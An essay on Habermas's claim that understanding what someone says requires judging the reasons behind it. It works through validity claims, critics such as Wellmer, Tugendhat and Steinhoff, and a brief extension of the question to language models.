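# Whether understanding an utterance requires assessing the reasons behind it

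## Habermas's claim and the terms it depends on

Jürgen Habermas (June 1929 – March 2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. His main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981, in English 1984), is a study of how people coordinate their actions by talking to one another, and of the part that reasons play in this. In its first volume, he claimed that an interpreter cannot understand what someone says without grasping the reasons that could support it, and cannot grasp those reasons without taking a position on them. The position may be a yes, a no, or a deliberate decision to leave the matter open. On this view, someone who tried only to record what people say and why they say it, without assessing any of it, would record it inaccurately.

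Habermas makes the claim in chapter I, section 4, "The Problem of Understanding Meaning in the Social Sciences", and calls it disquieting. It rests on a theory of meaning, on which we understand an utterance when we know what would make it acceptable, and on an argument that nobody can describe a reason without evaluating it. Whether either holds up depends a good deal on how one understands "evaluating", so I begin with the terms.

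### The problem Habermas wanted to solve

The section is about how a social scientist can understand the people she studies. Like a physicist, she interprets her data in the light of a theory, but people, unlike particles, have their own views of what they are doing. They already distinguish gifts from bribes and jokes from insults before a sociologist studies them. Habermas borrows the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's term for this, a "double" hermeneutic (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation), because the social scientist interprets a world that its inhabitants have already interpreted.

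For Habermas, the problem of how understanding can be objective arises before there is any theory, when the researcher collects her data. If she only observed, in the strict sense, she would collect sounds and movements. To hear a promise in the sounds, she has to rely on what she knows as an ordinary speaker, and in that respect she has no better access to social life than the people she studies. She also cannot check this everyday knowledge the way an experimenter checks an instrument. Habermas therefore asks how understanding can be objective if only someone who takes part in communication can have it.

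In the German "positivism dispute", Habermas followed Theodor Adorno in arguing against modelling the social sciences on the natural sciences (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jürgen Habermas*). One of his targets was value-neutrality, the idea that knowledge concerns only what is and never what ought to be. The sociologist Alfred Schutz had proposed a compromise in which researchers start from the meanings that actions have for the actors but stay detached. *Alfred Schutz and the 'Objectifying Attitude'* (Harrington, 2000) reports Habermas's objection that this detachment contradicts Schutz's own starting point, an account of interpretation as participation.

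Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, had gone further in Habermas's direction. He proposed that an interpreter can make sense of purposeful conduct by comparing it with what a fully informed and strictly rational person would have done in the same position. For example, a historian of a lost battle works out the general's best move and then asks why he made a different one. This already involves an assessment, since the historian has to decide which move was best. But Weber saw this as a method that a researcher might choose, whereas Habermas sets out to show that anyone interpreting communication has to make such an assessment.

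### A professor asks for a glass of water

A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as asserting, requesting or promising. The notion, which comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, separates the content of an utterance from what the speaker does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example "the ice is thin", which can be a plain statement about the ice or, to someone about to step on it, a warning.

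Habermas added that a person who speaks in earnest vouches for what she says. She claims that it is true, that it is right by the norms she shares with her hearer, and that she sincerely means it. He calls these validity claims. Speakers rarely spell them out, but in effect they guarantee that they can give reasons if challenged.

Habermas illustrates the claim in a later chapter of the same volume, which Maeve Cooke included in her collection of his essays, *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998). A professor asks a seminar participant to bring her a glass of water. He can refuse by saying that the request is improper ("You can't treat me like one of your employees"), that it is insincere because she only wants to make him look bad in front of the others, or that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends.

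The refusal about the tap shows how a request can involve a claim to truth even though it states no fact. Habermas answers that the professor takes certain facts for granted when she asks, such as that there is water within reach, and the participant can dispute them. Similarly, a report can be out of place and a confession embarrassing, although neither is an order or a promise, because the speaker also enters into a relation with the hearer that may or may not be proper. So every earnest speech act can be challenged on all three counts, though one is usually in the foreground: truth for a statement, rightness for an order or a promise, and sincerity for an avowal of feeling.

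Habermas distinguishes the claim to truth from the claim to sincerity, even though anyone who sincerely asserts something also takes it to be true. His example is the sentence "It is raining now". A hearer can answer that it isn't raining, which disputes the sentence's truth, or that the speaker doesn't mean it, which disputes the speaker's sincerity and is possible even when it is raining.

Habermas settled on three validity claims because he thought that every speech act was open to these three challenges and that no others were on a par with them. He considered relevance, one of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, as a candidate but rejected it, partly because some redundant talk is almost compulsory at certain social gatherings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his case for the number three question-begging and reports a counterexample from Andreas Dorschel,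 that one can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. The criticism seems fair, but it does little to weaken the claim about understanding, since the question of whether a hearer has to weigh the reasons behind validity claims would remain even if there were two or five of them.

To take a position is to answer a validity claim with yes, no or a deliberate abstention. Allowing abstention makes Habermas's claim weaker than it first sounds. Suppose the participant has never been in the building and doesn't know where the taps are, so he cannot tell whether the professor's request makes sense. He has still taken a position, by abstaining, if he has considered the question and sees what he would need to know to settle it. Never having considered the question does not count as abstaining. Habermas says something similar about reasons in general, that to understand one is to understand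 why it is sound, why it is unsound, or why nobody can decide the matter for the time being.

### Participants and observers

The seminar participant and the professor can answer each other. Habermas calls the stance of people in this situation the performative attitude. Its opposite is what he calls the third-person or "objectivating" attitude, the stance of an observer who describes what speakers do without answering them.

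He took the contrast from the Norwegian philosopher Hans Skjervheim, who in 1959 distinguished three ways of dealing with another person's words. In the passage Habermas quotes, Skjervheim says we can treat them "as sounds merely". We can also understand them and register the fact that the person said them. Or we can treat them as a claim to knowledge, which may be true or false and concerns us as much as it does the speaker. Skjervheim thought that the other person is an object for us in the first two cases and is a fellow subject only in the third.

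Most of the dispute over Habermas's thesis is about the middle option. It describes what most people would expect of a careful reporter or ethnographer, who understands what an informant says, records it as the informant's belief, and keeps her own opinion out of it. Skjervheim treated this as a real possibility, but Habermas suspects that nobody can grasp the content of an utterance without taking some position on the claim that comes with it.

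Habermas does not require the ethnographer to join the conversation. The participants want something from it, as when the professor wants water or the student wants to follow the seminar. A researcher wants only to understand it, and her other goals belong to her own academic work. Habermas calls her a virtual participant and models her on a scholar who deciphers documents written centuries ago. The scholar cannot reply to the authors, but Habermas holds that she has to do the same interpretive work as someone they were addressing, including taking a position.

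### Agreement and influence

Habermas also distinguishes communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do through an agreement based on reasons they accept. In strategic action, a person tries to influence others for the sake of his own success. People pursue practical goals in both. If the participant fetches the professor's water because he finds her request reasonable, the two have acted communicatively. If he fetches it because she has hinted at his grade, she has got the same result by acting strategically.

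Strategic action need not involve deceit. A speaker who gives a command backed only by a threat is open about what she wants, but Habermas counts her as acting strategically because she has given the hearer nothing to which he could say a reasoned yes or no. His own example illustrates the concealed kind, since the participant who accuses the professor of wanting to show him up suspects that an apparently ordinary request serves another purpose.

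Habermas tends to describe strategic actors as self-centred calculators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics who point out that people can act strategically without being selfish, and can cooperate stably while doing so. That seems right, but the distinction between strategic and communicative action doesn't depend on selfishness. It depends on whether the speaker relies on the hearer's own assessment of the reasons or tries to get a result regardless of that assessment. A manipulator therefore also needs to know which reasons other people find convincing, and may know this very well without being disposed to act on those reasons himself.

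### Four things that "assessing a reason" can mean

Habermas's central word, *Verständigung*, usually translated as "reaching understanding", is ambiguous, and the ambiguity carries over into the debate. At the minimum, Habermas writes, it means that two people understand an expression in the same way. At the other end of its range, it shades into *Einverständnis*, or agreement, which comes about when the hearer accepts what the speaker has put forward. Critics have long complained that he slides from one sense to the other. "Assessing" has a similar range of meanings, which the glass of water example helps to distinguish.

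Imagine a sociologist at the back of the room, studying how academics treat their students. She hears the participant refuse because the tap is too far away.

First, she can *identify* the reason by recognising what he is offering in support of what. This is easy here, because he offers the distance in support of his refusal. Other cases can be harder. A visitor who knew the language but not how universities work might hear the remark about employees as a complaint about staff pay, and miss that it was a reason for refusing.

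The sociologist can also *reconstruct* the reason by working out why it counts as support by the participant's own standards. Distance is a ground for refusing only together with assumptions he has not stated: that the professor wants the water during the session, that the participant came to hear the discussion, and that a small favour should not make him miss the rest of it. She can apparently fill in these assumptions without saying whether she agrees.

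To *judge* the reason, she has to decide by her own standards whether it supports the refusal. She may know of a kitchen next door, in which case the reason fails. She might accept that the tap is as far away as he says but still find it a poor excuse, because she thinks a speaker with a dry throat matters more than twenty minutes of seminar. Or she may not know the building and leave the question open.

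*Accepting* a claim goes further than judging it, because it means saying yes to the claim and taking on the commitments that follow. A professor who accepts the participant's refusal commits herself to not asking again and not holding it against him later. Judging and accepting can each happen without the other. She might judge his reason a good one and still not accept the refusal, because she has a tablet to swallow and nobody else to send. A timid participant might accept her request and go at once, without weighing any reasons.

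Habermas claims that understanding an utterance requires assessing the reasons behind it, not just identifying and reconstructing them. It does not require accepting them, since an interpreter can also reject them or abstain. It is hard to deny that understanding requires identifying reasons, at least where a speaker gives some. According to Habermas, a person who imagines how a speaker would defend what he said is drawn into assessing that defence, and she does so by standards that she has to regard as correct, not just by standards she found among the people she studies. If a sociologist can lay out a participant's reasoning in full without assessing it, Habermas is wrong about understanding, however much else in his theory survives. The rest of the text asks which of the four acts understanding needs.

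### From interpreters to predictors

The same question arises for language models, a kind of interpreter that Habermas did not have in mind in 1981. A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the program over a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word or part of a word that actually followed. The resulting model can continue almost any sort of text. Developers then fit it to a job in post-training, where they train it further, for instance on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, until it works as an assistant that answers questions or as an agent that carries out tasks.

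Much of what people write consists of giving reasons and responding to them. If the pretraining texts included a transcript of the seminar, the model would have to predict the participant's reply from the professor's request. To predict it well, the model would need some grasp of which objections a person in his place could raise and which he would think worth raising. One question is whether a system that predicts human discourse must judge the reasons in it, or whether identifying and reconstructing them is enough. If the system does judge them, a second question is whether finding a reason good would move it to act on that reason, or whether its judgement would be a skill that serves any purpose equally well, as the manipulator's does.

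## Understanding an utterance as knowing what would make it acceptable

Habermas's claim about interpreters depends on a theory of meaning that he summarized in one sentence in 1981: "We understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable." A speech act is acceptable, in his sense, when a hearer would have good reason to say yes to it, and its acceptability conditions are the conditions under which he would have such a reason. When the professor asks for a glass of water, these conditions concern the three points on which the participant could challenge her. He understands her request if he knows that its acceptability depends on these points, whether or not he fetches the water.

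The principle explains understanding an utterance as knowing what would make it acceptable. It does not require the hearer to accept the utterance, so it allows for the fact that people understand a great deal that they reject. Habermas took this approach from philosophers who had explained the meaning of statements in terms of their truth.

### From truth conditions to reasons

The German logician Gottlob Frege held that we understand a sentence when we know the conditions under which it is true. Someone who understands "There is water in the jug" knows what the jug would have to contain for the sentence to be true, even if she has never looked inside. Frege treated whole sentences, rather than names, as the basic units of meaning. Habermas illustrates this with a croupier who calls out "red". The players understand him because they silently expand the word to "Red has won", which they can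 accept or dispute.

Frege did not explain how people find out whether a sentence's truth conditions hold. One can check the jug by looking, but the British philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that there is no such simple check for a prediction, a law of nature, or a claim about what would have happened if things had gone differently. As Habermas reports the argument, truth conditions can explain understanding only if speakers and hearers can recognise them, and often they can do so only through reasons. So a hearer understands a statement when he knows what kinds of reasons would entitle a speaker to make it. Nobody can observe a collapse that never happened, but a hearer who understands "The bridge would have collapsed if the lorry had crossed it" knows that the lorry's weight is relevant to the claim and its colour is not.

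Habermas thought that Dummett had stopped too early. Dummett dealt only with statements, and a person could carry out his tests alone. Habermas wanted reasons that could convince somebody else in a discussion, and he wanted them for all three validity claims. For this he drew on the psychologist Karl Bühler, who in 1934 described every utterance as related at once to a speaker, to the world and to a hearer. Habermas assigns a claim to each relation: sincerity to the speaker, truth to the world, and rightness to the dealings between speaker and hearer. A hearer then has to know two things about any speech act, as in these examples adapted from his:

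| Speech act | What the hearer must know about its content | What he must know about its backing |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction that rain will ruin the holiday | What would make the prediction true | When a speaker could have convincing reasons to believe it |
| A confession that the speaker loathes what the hearer did | When a person could feel such loathing | When she would mean it, and what later conduct would fit with it |
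| A flight attendant's order to stop smoking | What the passenger would have to do | When she could have convincing grounds for the order, such as safety regulations |

The confession fits the pattern least well. Habermas himself says that a speaker cannot prove her sincerity by giving reasons and can only make it credible by how she goes on to behave. So for sincerity, one of the three validity claims, the hearer has to know about evidence from the speaker's conduct, which she cannot supply in an argument.

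The principle is most convincing for utterances that depend on a lot of reasoning. Habermas mentions a court's judgment in a complicated case and a physicist's explanation of a natural event. Somebody who recognised every word of the judgment, but had no idea what sort of reason could support or overturn it, would not have understood it. It is hard to see how she could have the concept of negligence, for example, without some idea of what counts as evidence of it. This weakens the objection that she lacks only the legal concepts and that the reasons are a separate matter.

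### The beggar and the bank robber

Orders and requests are neither true nor false, so they test whether Dummett's idea applies beyond statements. In 1981 Habermas divided them into two kinds. A flight attendant who tells a passenger to stop smoking relies on regulations, and a passenger who disputes those regulations has to say what is wrong with them. Her order therefore raises a validity claim. Someone without such authority who tells a stranger to stop smoking merely expresses what she wants. Habermas said that she raises a "power claim", which the stranger understands when he knows what he would have to do and what threat or reward she could use to make him do it.

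A bare command is a complete speech act that people readily understand, yet on Habermas's account it carries no validity claim. If a hearer needs to know only about threats and rewards to understand it, then understanding cannot always be a matter of knowing what would support a validity claim. The philosophers Rolf Zimmermann, Ernst Tugendhat and Erling Skjei pressed Habermas on bare commands, and in a 1986 reply he accepted that he had got caught up in contradictions.

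His example in the reply is a bank robber who points a revolver and shouts "Hands up!" Habermas now calls this a limiting case and says he was wrong to treat such commands as a separate class. He adds that, as a sociologist, he ought to have known that sheer power and recognised authority lie on a continuum. He therefore explains all commands on the model of the flight attendant's order, and treats the robber's as a degenerate version in which the gun has replaced the norm. The robber's command is "parasitic", meaning that the bank teller can understand it only because she knows how commands work when the speaker has a right to give them.

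She may not need to know this. In a footnote to the same reply, Habermas says that children first learn simple commands, reinforced by sanctions, and only later learn commands backed by a norm. A toddler who understands "Stop that!" from what happens when she carries on doesn't seem to be relying on an idea of rightful authority that she has yet to acquire. Habermas could answer that he means a conceptual dependence, so the order of learning doesn't matter. He would then have to show that people who only ever threatened one another could not understand one another's commands, and he doesn't argue for that in the reply.

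Tugendhat (1985) gives the other example in *Habermas on Communicative Action*. A foreigner newly arrived in a town hears a child say "Give me some money." He seems to understand her as soon as he knows what he would have to do to comply. Habermas, who sets the scene in Lima, answers that the foreigner would then know only what the child wants done. To understand her words as a request, he must also know what entitles her to expect it of him, for instance that children in Lima may beg from foreigners. As evidence, Habermas considers how the man might refuse. "I have no money on me" disputes a fact, and "You must be joking" disputes her sincerity. He disputes the claim she has openly raised only if he answers, for example, that nobody should have to beg nowadays.

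A foreigner who has just arrived would not know the local custom. Habermas allows for this by saying that a very weak norm is enough, such as that one ought to help children in distress, or human beings in general. But a hard-hearted visitor who recognised no such duty would still fully understand the child. He needs to know that people defend or criticise requests by appealing to what they owe one another, but not which norm, if any, supports this one.

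Albrecht Wellmer reaches much the same view in *¿Que es una teoria pragmatica de la significacion?*, an essay on Habermas's principle. According to Wellmer, a hearer understands an imperative if he knows what kind of act it is and what would count as carrying it out. Whether he should accept it depends on the norms of the situation, and knowing those norms is different from knowing what the words mean. Statements about the world fit Habermas's principle better, because someone who didn't know what could count for or against "It is raining" would hardly know what the sentence meant.

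Habermas himself moved some way in this direction. In a 1996 essay he writes that a bare imperative does raise validity claims, but only to truth and sincerity. A hearer told "Give me the money I need now" can answer that he couldn't raise the sum so quickly, or that the speaker really wants affection. "I don't owe you anything" is relevant only if the speaker is invoking a debt or some other norm. Habermas treats announcements similarly. If a colleague says she will sign a contract in Tokyo tomorrow, the hearer can take her seriously because he sees that she has good reasons given her own preferences, which he need not share. Habermas calls such reasons "publicly intelligible", in contrast to reasons that everyone could accept. This looks much like reconstructing a reason without judging it, which he elsewhere says no one can do.

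Habermas gave up the separate class of power-backed commands and, ten years later, the idea that every imperative appeals to a norm, but he kept the principle. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), he recalls having to defend his approach doggedly against Tugendhat, and repeats that speakers must be ready to give reasons for the claims they raise.

### Understanding and agreeing

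The sociologist Jeffrey Alexander objected that Habermas confuses understanding an utterance with agreeing to it, and so slips his own values into a definition. The suspicion is natural, because Habermas wants to draw a standard for criticising societies from the way people ordinarily talk, and he would find it far too easily if understanding one another already meant agreeing.

Habermas answered by distinguishing two kinds of success a speaker can have. She succeeds in a narrow sense when the hearer understands her, and in a broader sense when he also accepts what she says. If he understands a warning but ignores it, she has succeeded only in the narrow sense. Habermas still holds that understanding and acceptance are internally connected. He says that anyone who did not know that utterances serve to bring about agreement would not know what it is to understand one.

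The distinction answers Alexander's charge, but it also limits what Habermas can conclude from the connection. A spectator must know that each chess player is trying to win in order to follow the game, but he need not care who does. Similarly, a hearer may have to know that an assertion is meant to convince him, but knowing this need not bring him any closer to being convinced. Habermas doesn't always respect this limit. In a 1988 essay, he writes that the hearer's yes or no determines whether he "understands and accepts" what the speaker offers. Taken literally, that would mean a person who says no has failed to understand.

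Wellmer finds a related problem in the principle's wording, which refers to knowing what *makes* a speech act acceptable. This wording works well for cases like a guest asking for the salt at breakfast, where the others see at once what makes the request acceptable because the situation supplies the reasons. But if all understanding were like this, nobody could understand an utterance and still have grounds for rejecting it. So in general, understanding can require only that the hearer know what *would* make the utterance acceptable.

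### How much a hearer has to know

Even in this conditional form, the principle conflates two things that Wellmer separates: a speaker's standing knowledge of what words and sentences mean, and her understanding of a particular utterance. His example is "I want a steak". It is an order when said to a waitress, but it expresses a longing when said to a friend halfway up a mountain. A lecturer might use it as an example sentence, and an actor might say it on stage without expressing any wish of his own. The words mean the same each time, and the hearer works out from the situation what the speaker is doing with them. Wellmer concludes that knowledge of acceptability conditions is part of the standing knowledge. The hearer relies on it to understand an utterance, but he also has to grasp the situation.

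Wellmer then asks what this general knowledge contains. The answer is fairly simple for kinds of speech act, since a person knows what "promise" means if she knows what makes promises acceptable. It is harder for the content of a promise or assertion. Suppose a speaker asserts that all philosophers since Plato have misread his allegory of the cave. Habermas's general condition is that she must have good reasons to vouch for the truth of what she says. This condition applies to every assertion, so it cannot explain what this one means. To explain that, the principle would have to refer to reasons that bear specifically on Plato and his readers.

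No hearer could list all such reasons. Wellmer observes that most people have no idea how meteorologists arrive at a forecast, yet understand it perfectly well because they know what weather would confirm it. He treats this as a problem of wording the principle for predictions and sets predictions aside. But he finds a similar gap in statements about the past. When an expert says that a skeleton is at least ten thousand years old, few of her hearers could name her reasons. She doesn't know all the possible reasons either, since someone may always find new evidence or a better dating method. Part of what a hearer knows is also a practical skill that he couldn't fully put into words, such as recognizing a maggoty apple.

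There is no clear line between reasons that belong to the language and reasons that can be left to experts, which makes it hard to rescue the principle by requiring a hearer to know only the first kind. To understand the claim that a gun went off half a metre from the victim's head, a hearer has to know something about what guns do, which is knowledge of the world as much as of the word "gun". He need not know which marks on the skin a forensic scientist would use to judge the distance. Habermas agrees that knowledge of a language cannot be sharply separated from knowledge of the world, and suggests that knowledge of the world may simply depend on a longer chain of reasons.

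Wellmer accepts that the line is blurred and shifts over time, but he argues that there must be one at any given time, because otherwise nobody could learn from experience. If every reason for dating a skeleton were part of what "ten thousand years old" means, a new dating method would change the meaning of the phrase, and we could not learn anything new about the skeleton from it. Understanding therefore requires a grasp of some of the relevant reasons, of the kind that competent speakers share, but never all of them. A hearer can understand the expert without having heard of radiocarbon, but not without realising that the age of the skeleton depends on when the person died.

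### Two ways of doing without reasons

A defender of truth conditions could say that the forecast and the skeleton show more than Wellmer allows. If people can understand a statement with no idea what would support it, perhaps they don't need the reasons to understand it. A child who has just learnt about prime numbers might hear from her teacher that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. She couldn't follow a proof of this and may have no idea what one would look like. She still knows what would have to be so for it to be true, because she knows what the words mean and how they fit together.

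Dummett asked what knowing a sentence's truth conditions amounts to in someone who cannot tell whether they hold. The child can check that eight is three plus five, and she knows that a single even number that is not the sum of two primes would refute the teacher, so she knows some of the reasons that would count. The defender of truth conditions will say that she knows these reasons because she understands the sentence, whereas Habermas, following Dummett, says that knowing them is part of understanding it. Examples are unlikely to settle this, because people so rarely understand a sentence without knowing such reasons, or know the reasons without understanding the sentence. The disagreement makes little practical difference to an interpreter, because on either view someone who understands a statement will usually have some idea of what counts for or against it.

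Truth conditions are less good at explaining the differences between kinds of speech act. The philosophers Erik Stenius and Anthony Kenny tried to explain commands by reversing the relation between words and facts. A statement is supposed to fit the world, whereas the hearer of a command is supposed to make the world fit the words. This distinguishes "You will stop smoking" as a prediction from the same words as an order, but it doesn't distinguish an order from a plea, because the same action would satisfy both. Habermas objects that a hearer can tell them apart only by knowing what backs the speaker's demand. This is a good objection, but it also suggests a compromise in which truth conditions explain an utterance's content and acceptability conditions explain what kind of act it is. Wellmer notes that Dummett recommended a similar division. Habermas goes further, holding that the reasons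 for an assertion also help to fix its content.

The British philosopher Paul Grice started from the speaker's intention. In Habermas's summary, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends to bring the hearer to a belief or a decision, at least partly by getting him to recognise that intention. Recognising her intention is enough to understand her. Suppose a traveller who doesn't know the local language holds out an empty cup and points to her mouth. A passer-by sees, without relying on a shared language, that she wants water and wants him to see it. Grice's account also easily explains the bank robber case, because the teller grasps the robber's intention at once.

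Habermas replies that cases like the traveller's are marginal and that people normally communicate in a common language. He also takes up P. F. Strawson's problem of hidden intentions. A speaker may want her hearer to recognise one intention while she conceals another, and if we require him to recognise the second as well, she may be concealing a third. Stephen Schiffer tried to stop this regress by appealing to what both parties know in common, but Habermas argues that such knowledge presupposes the mutual understanding Grice set out to explain. Wellmer adds that speakers are less free in what they mean than Grice implies. If somebody says "I promise to come tomorrow" when both sides expect a promise, she may be lying, but it is hard to see what she could mean other than a promise.

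These are objections to Grice's account of where meaning comes from, and none of them shows that a hearer needs to know what would support an utterance. Habermas (1996) comes closer. He argues that a person who asserts something wants her hearer to be convinced of it and would not be satisfied if he merely noted that she believed it. That is usually true, but it is another intention that a hearer can recognise without being convinced. A more serious difficulty for Grice is that recognising an intention to convince is not enough for understanding. A visitor to a physics lecture may see that the lecturer wants her to believe a sentence about angular momentum and still not understand the sentence. She does not grasp the content of the belief, so Grice's account still needs an explanation of what it takes to grasp a content.

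The principle therefore establishes something about interpreters, but less than Habermas needs. Suppose three students hear the professor ask for water. One fetches it, another refuses, and the third cannot decide whether the request is reasonable. All three may have understood her equally well, so their understanding cannot consist in the verdicts they reached. They share a rough and incomplete knowledge of which reasons would count for and against doing as she asks. Habermas needs a further argument to show that they could not have this knowledge without also judging the reasons.

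## The argument that a reason cannot be understood without being judged

The three students in the seminar know roughly which reasons would count for and against fetching the water. Habermas thinks that they could not know even this much without judging those reasons. The core of his argument takes up about a page of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. He repeated it in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983, in English 1990), and in 1985 he defended it against Thomas McCarthy, the American philosopher who had translated the earlier book. Habermas doesn't number his steps, but they come to this:

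1. To understand an utterance, an interpreter has to know the reasons that could support it.
2. She grasps something as a reason only if she grasps it together with its claim to support something.
3. She cannot see this support in the third-person attitude, as an observer who only records what people say.
4. She therefore has to weigh the reason herself, which ends in a yes, a no or an abstention.

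If all this is true, nobody can understand an utterance without taking a position on the reasons behind it. But the argument moves from a reason being offered as support to the reason actually providing support, and these are different. A court clerk can see that a witness offers her sighting of a car as evidence against the defendant without asking himself whether it is. Habermas has to show that an interpreter cannot properly understand that a reason is offered as support without considering whether it provides any.

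Habermas's answer is that nobody can merely describe a reason. A doctor can describe a bruise's colour and size without judging whether it is right or wrong, but reasons "cannot be described in the attitude of a third person" (quoted in Chernilo 2017, *Language*). His 1985 explanation is that an interpreter can always expand a reason into an argument, and to understand an argument she has to work through it herself. This takes some standard of rationality, which she may apply only intuitively. She starts with her own and, while using it, takes it to hold for everyone. If it conflicts with the speaker's standard, she must either revise hers or conclude that his has only limited validity.

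### Reasons the hearer does not know

Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, disputes the argument's premise that understanding an utterance requires knowing the reasons for it. His example is a secretary whose boss says "Please bring me a coffee." The secretary believes that only a clause in his employment contract could justify this. When they discuss it, he comes to accept that his boss's position and general custom are enough. He has learnt of a new reason, but he understood the request all along, which is why he was able to reject it.

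Steinhoff concludes from this that Habermas faces a dilemma. If Habermas means that a hearer must know the specific reasons, the secretary is a counterexample. If he means only general kinds of reason, such as moral reasons or conventions, these could support almost any speech act, so a hearer can't use them to identify the one he has heard. Even knowing the exact reasons may not be enough. A man who rings a theatre can say that he would like to know if there are tickets for tonight, ask whether there are any, or tell the clerk to let him know. These are different speech acts, but he could defend each by saying that he spoke politely and that the box office is there to give information.

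Steinhoff also argues that Habermas's theory is circular. "Close the window!" may be a command or a request, and different reasons would support each. On Habermas's theory, the hearer uses the reasons to tell whether it is a command or a request, but he has to know that already to identify the reasons.

The theatre example refutes the view that understanding a speech act consists in knowing the reasons for it. But the argument about judging depends only on the weaker claim that understanding requires some knowledge of reasons. The secretary has some, since he knows that it matters what a boss may ask for. The circle is also less serious on this reading, because a hearer can use the speaker's tone and position to settle both questions together.

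With the weaker premise, though, the argument applies at most to reasons that an interpreter knows of because the speaker gives them or plainly relies on them. If the secretary can understand the request while knowing only that his boss would need some entitlement to make it, he knows of no particular reason that he could judge.

### Joining a discussion without acting in it

Habermas uses the idea of a virtual participant to try to explain how a researcher can weigh such reasons while remaining a researcher. Suppose a historian reads the minutes of a town council's debate about a bridge. She has no vote, will never use the bridge and wants only to understand the debate. Habermas thinks she still has to weigh the councillors' reasons as they did.

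The example shows why the idea is attractive. The minutes record that an engineer said the riverbank was too soft, the mayor replied that the old bridge had stood for a century, and the council then adjourned. A historian who knew only who spoke and in what order could not explain the adjournment. She would have to see that the engineer had raised a serious difficulty and that the mayor had not answered it, since a much heavier bridge might sink where a light one had stood.

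Habermas's own argument for participation is more general. He says that describing an utterance requires understanding it, and that understanding it requires being able in principle to take part in producing such utterances. This seems right, but a person can have that ability without using it. A dictionary editor must know how to swear to define a swear word, but doesn't have to swear to define it. Similarly, the historian must be able to join in an argument about bridges, but it doesn't follow that she has to reach a view on this one.

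An interpreter who speaks for both sides of a conversation may also, in practice, favour her own. In introducing the English edition of Habermas's book, McCarthy writes that Habermas treats Marx, Weber and other classic authors as "virtual dialogue partners" from whom one can still learn. Rochberg-Halton (1989), in *Jurgen Habermas's Theory of Communicative Etherealization*, objects that these authors only appear to have their say, and that Habermas accepts whatever fits assumptions he already holds. Whether or not this is fair to the book, the danger is real. Habermas expects an interpreter to revise her standards when they turn out to be the worse ones, but the dead councillors cannot tell her that she has weighed their reasons badly.

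### Sound reasons and reasons held to be sound

A sceptic will say that the historian needs to know only what the councillors thought. The council adjourned because its members found the engineer's objection hard to answer, and they would have adjourned even if the objection had been poor. If so, she can report that they thought it sound as a fact about them, like their ages, without judging the objection herself.

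Habermas accepts that being sound and merely being considered sound "are not the same thing" (*Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, quoted in Monti 2026, *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*). But he denies that an interpreter can consider only whether reasons are thought to be sound, because she can understand them only if she takes them seriously and evaluates them. His evidence comes from obscure texts. To clear up an obscure passage, she has to explain why the reasons its author would have given no longer make immediate sense to us, and she can't explain this without noticing that they don't.

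Habermas makes a related point against the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who wanted to replace the idea of a valid argument with that of an argument we hold to be true at this time. Habermas answers that an observer could not even recognise arguing unless she had first learnt, as a participant, what it is to claim something that goes beyond what people around her happen to accept. Participants distinguish good arguments from those that merely win an audience's approval, a distinction that Rorty's observer has lost.

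This is a good reply to Rorty. "Held to be sound" depends on "sound" as "counterfeit" depends on "genuine", and someone who had never found a reason convincing could not understand what the councillors were doing. But the reply shows only that an interpreter must have judged some reasons at some time, not that they must judge every reason they understand. Similarly, someone who had never wanted anything could not understand what a bribe was, but a detective can understand a bribe without being tempted by it.

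In the passage, Monti is interested in text written by chatbots, which he thinks have no reasons of their own. A reader makes sense of such a text as if its author had reasons like her own. Here the two sides of the distinction separate in the opposite direction, because a reader can ask whether an argument in the text is sound even if nobody ever thought it was.

### A bad proof

Habermas's argument is strongest for proofs. Suppose a teacher asks for a proof that if the square of a whole number is even, the number is even. A student writes: "Let n be even. Then n = 2k for some whole number k. So n² = 4k², which is even." Every line is correct, but the student has proved the converse, that even numbers have even squares.

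In this case, the teacher cannot reconstruct the student's reasoning without judging it. If she only noted that he regards these lines as a proof, her report would be accurate but would miss what he did. She has to see that the lines support a different statement before she can work out that he began from what he was supposed to prove. She also cannot say that the proof is good by *his* standards, because his standards are the same as hers, and he would cross it out himself if she pointed to the mistake.

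A dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895 supports Habermas on a more general point, that accepting any number of statements about what follows from what is different from inferring something. In the dialogue, a Tortoise accepts the two premises of a simple argument in geometry but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds another premise of the same sort, and they never finish.

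An interpreter who never left the third-person attitude would be in the position of Lewis Carroll's Tortoise. She could list everything a speaker believes, including his beliefs about what supports what, but she couldn't make any inference he hadn't spelt out. To see what follows from his reasons, she has to make inferences herself. So Habermas is right that merely recording a speaker's reasons is not enough to understand them.

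Habermas's claim that she has to infer by standards she accepts doesn't follow. Intuitionist mathematicians reject a proof that something exists if the proof shows only that its non-existence would be contradictory. They require a method for finding it. A conventional mathematician can mark an exam in intuitionist mathematics and cross out a step that she would use in her own work. She works out for herself that the rules forbid the step, but she doesn't think the step itself is wrong.

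### Phlogiston and the limits of an outsider's judgement

The same thing can happen with assumptions about the world. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar went out when the air could absorb no more phlogiston. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley produced a gas, now called oxygen, in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He concluded that the gas must contain very little phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air".

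A modern chemist can go through Priestley's reasoning and find it rather good, because if phlogiston existed, a gas with room for more of it would keep a flame going. She also knows that phlogiston does not exist, and that the theory had trouble explaining why metals gain weight when they burn. To follow him, she needed to judge only that his inference was good, not whether the theory was true.

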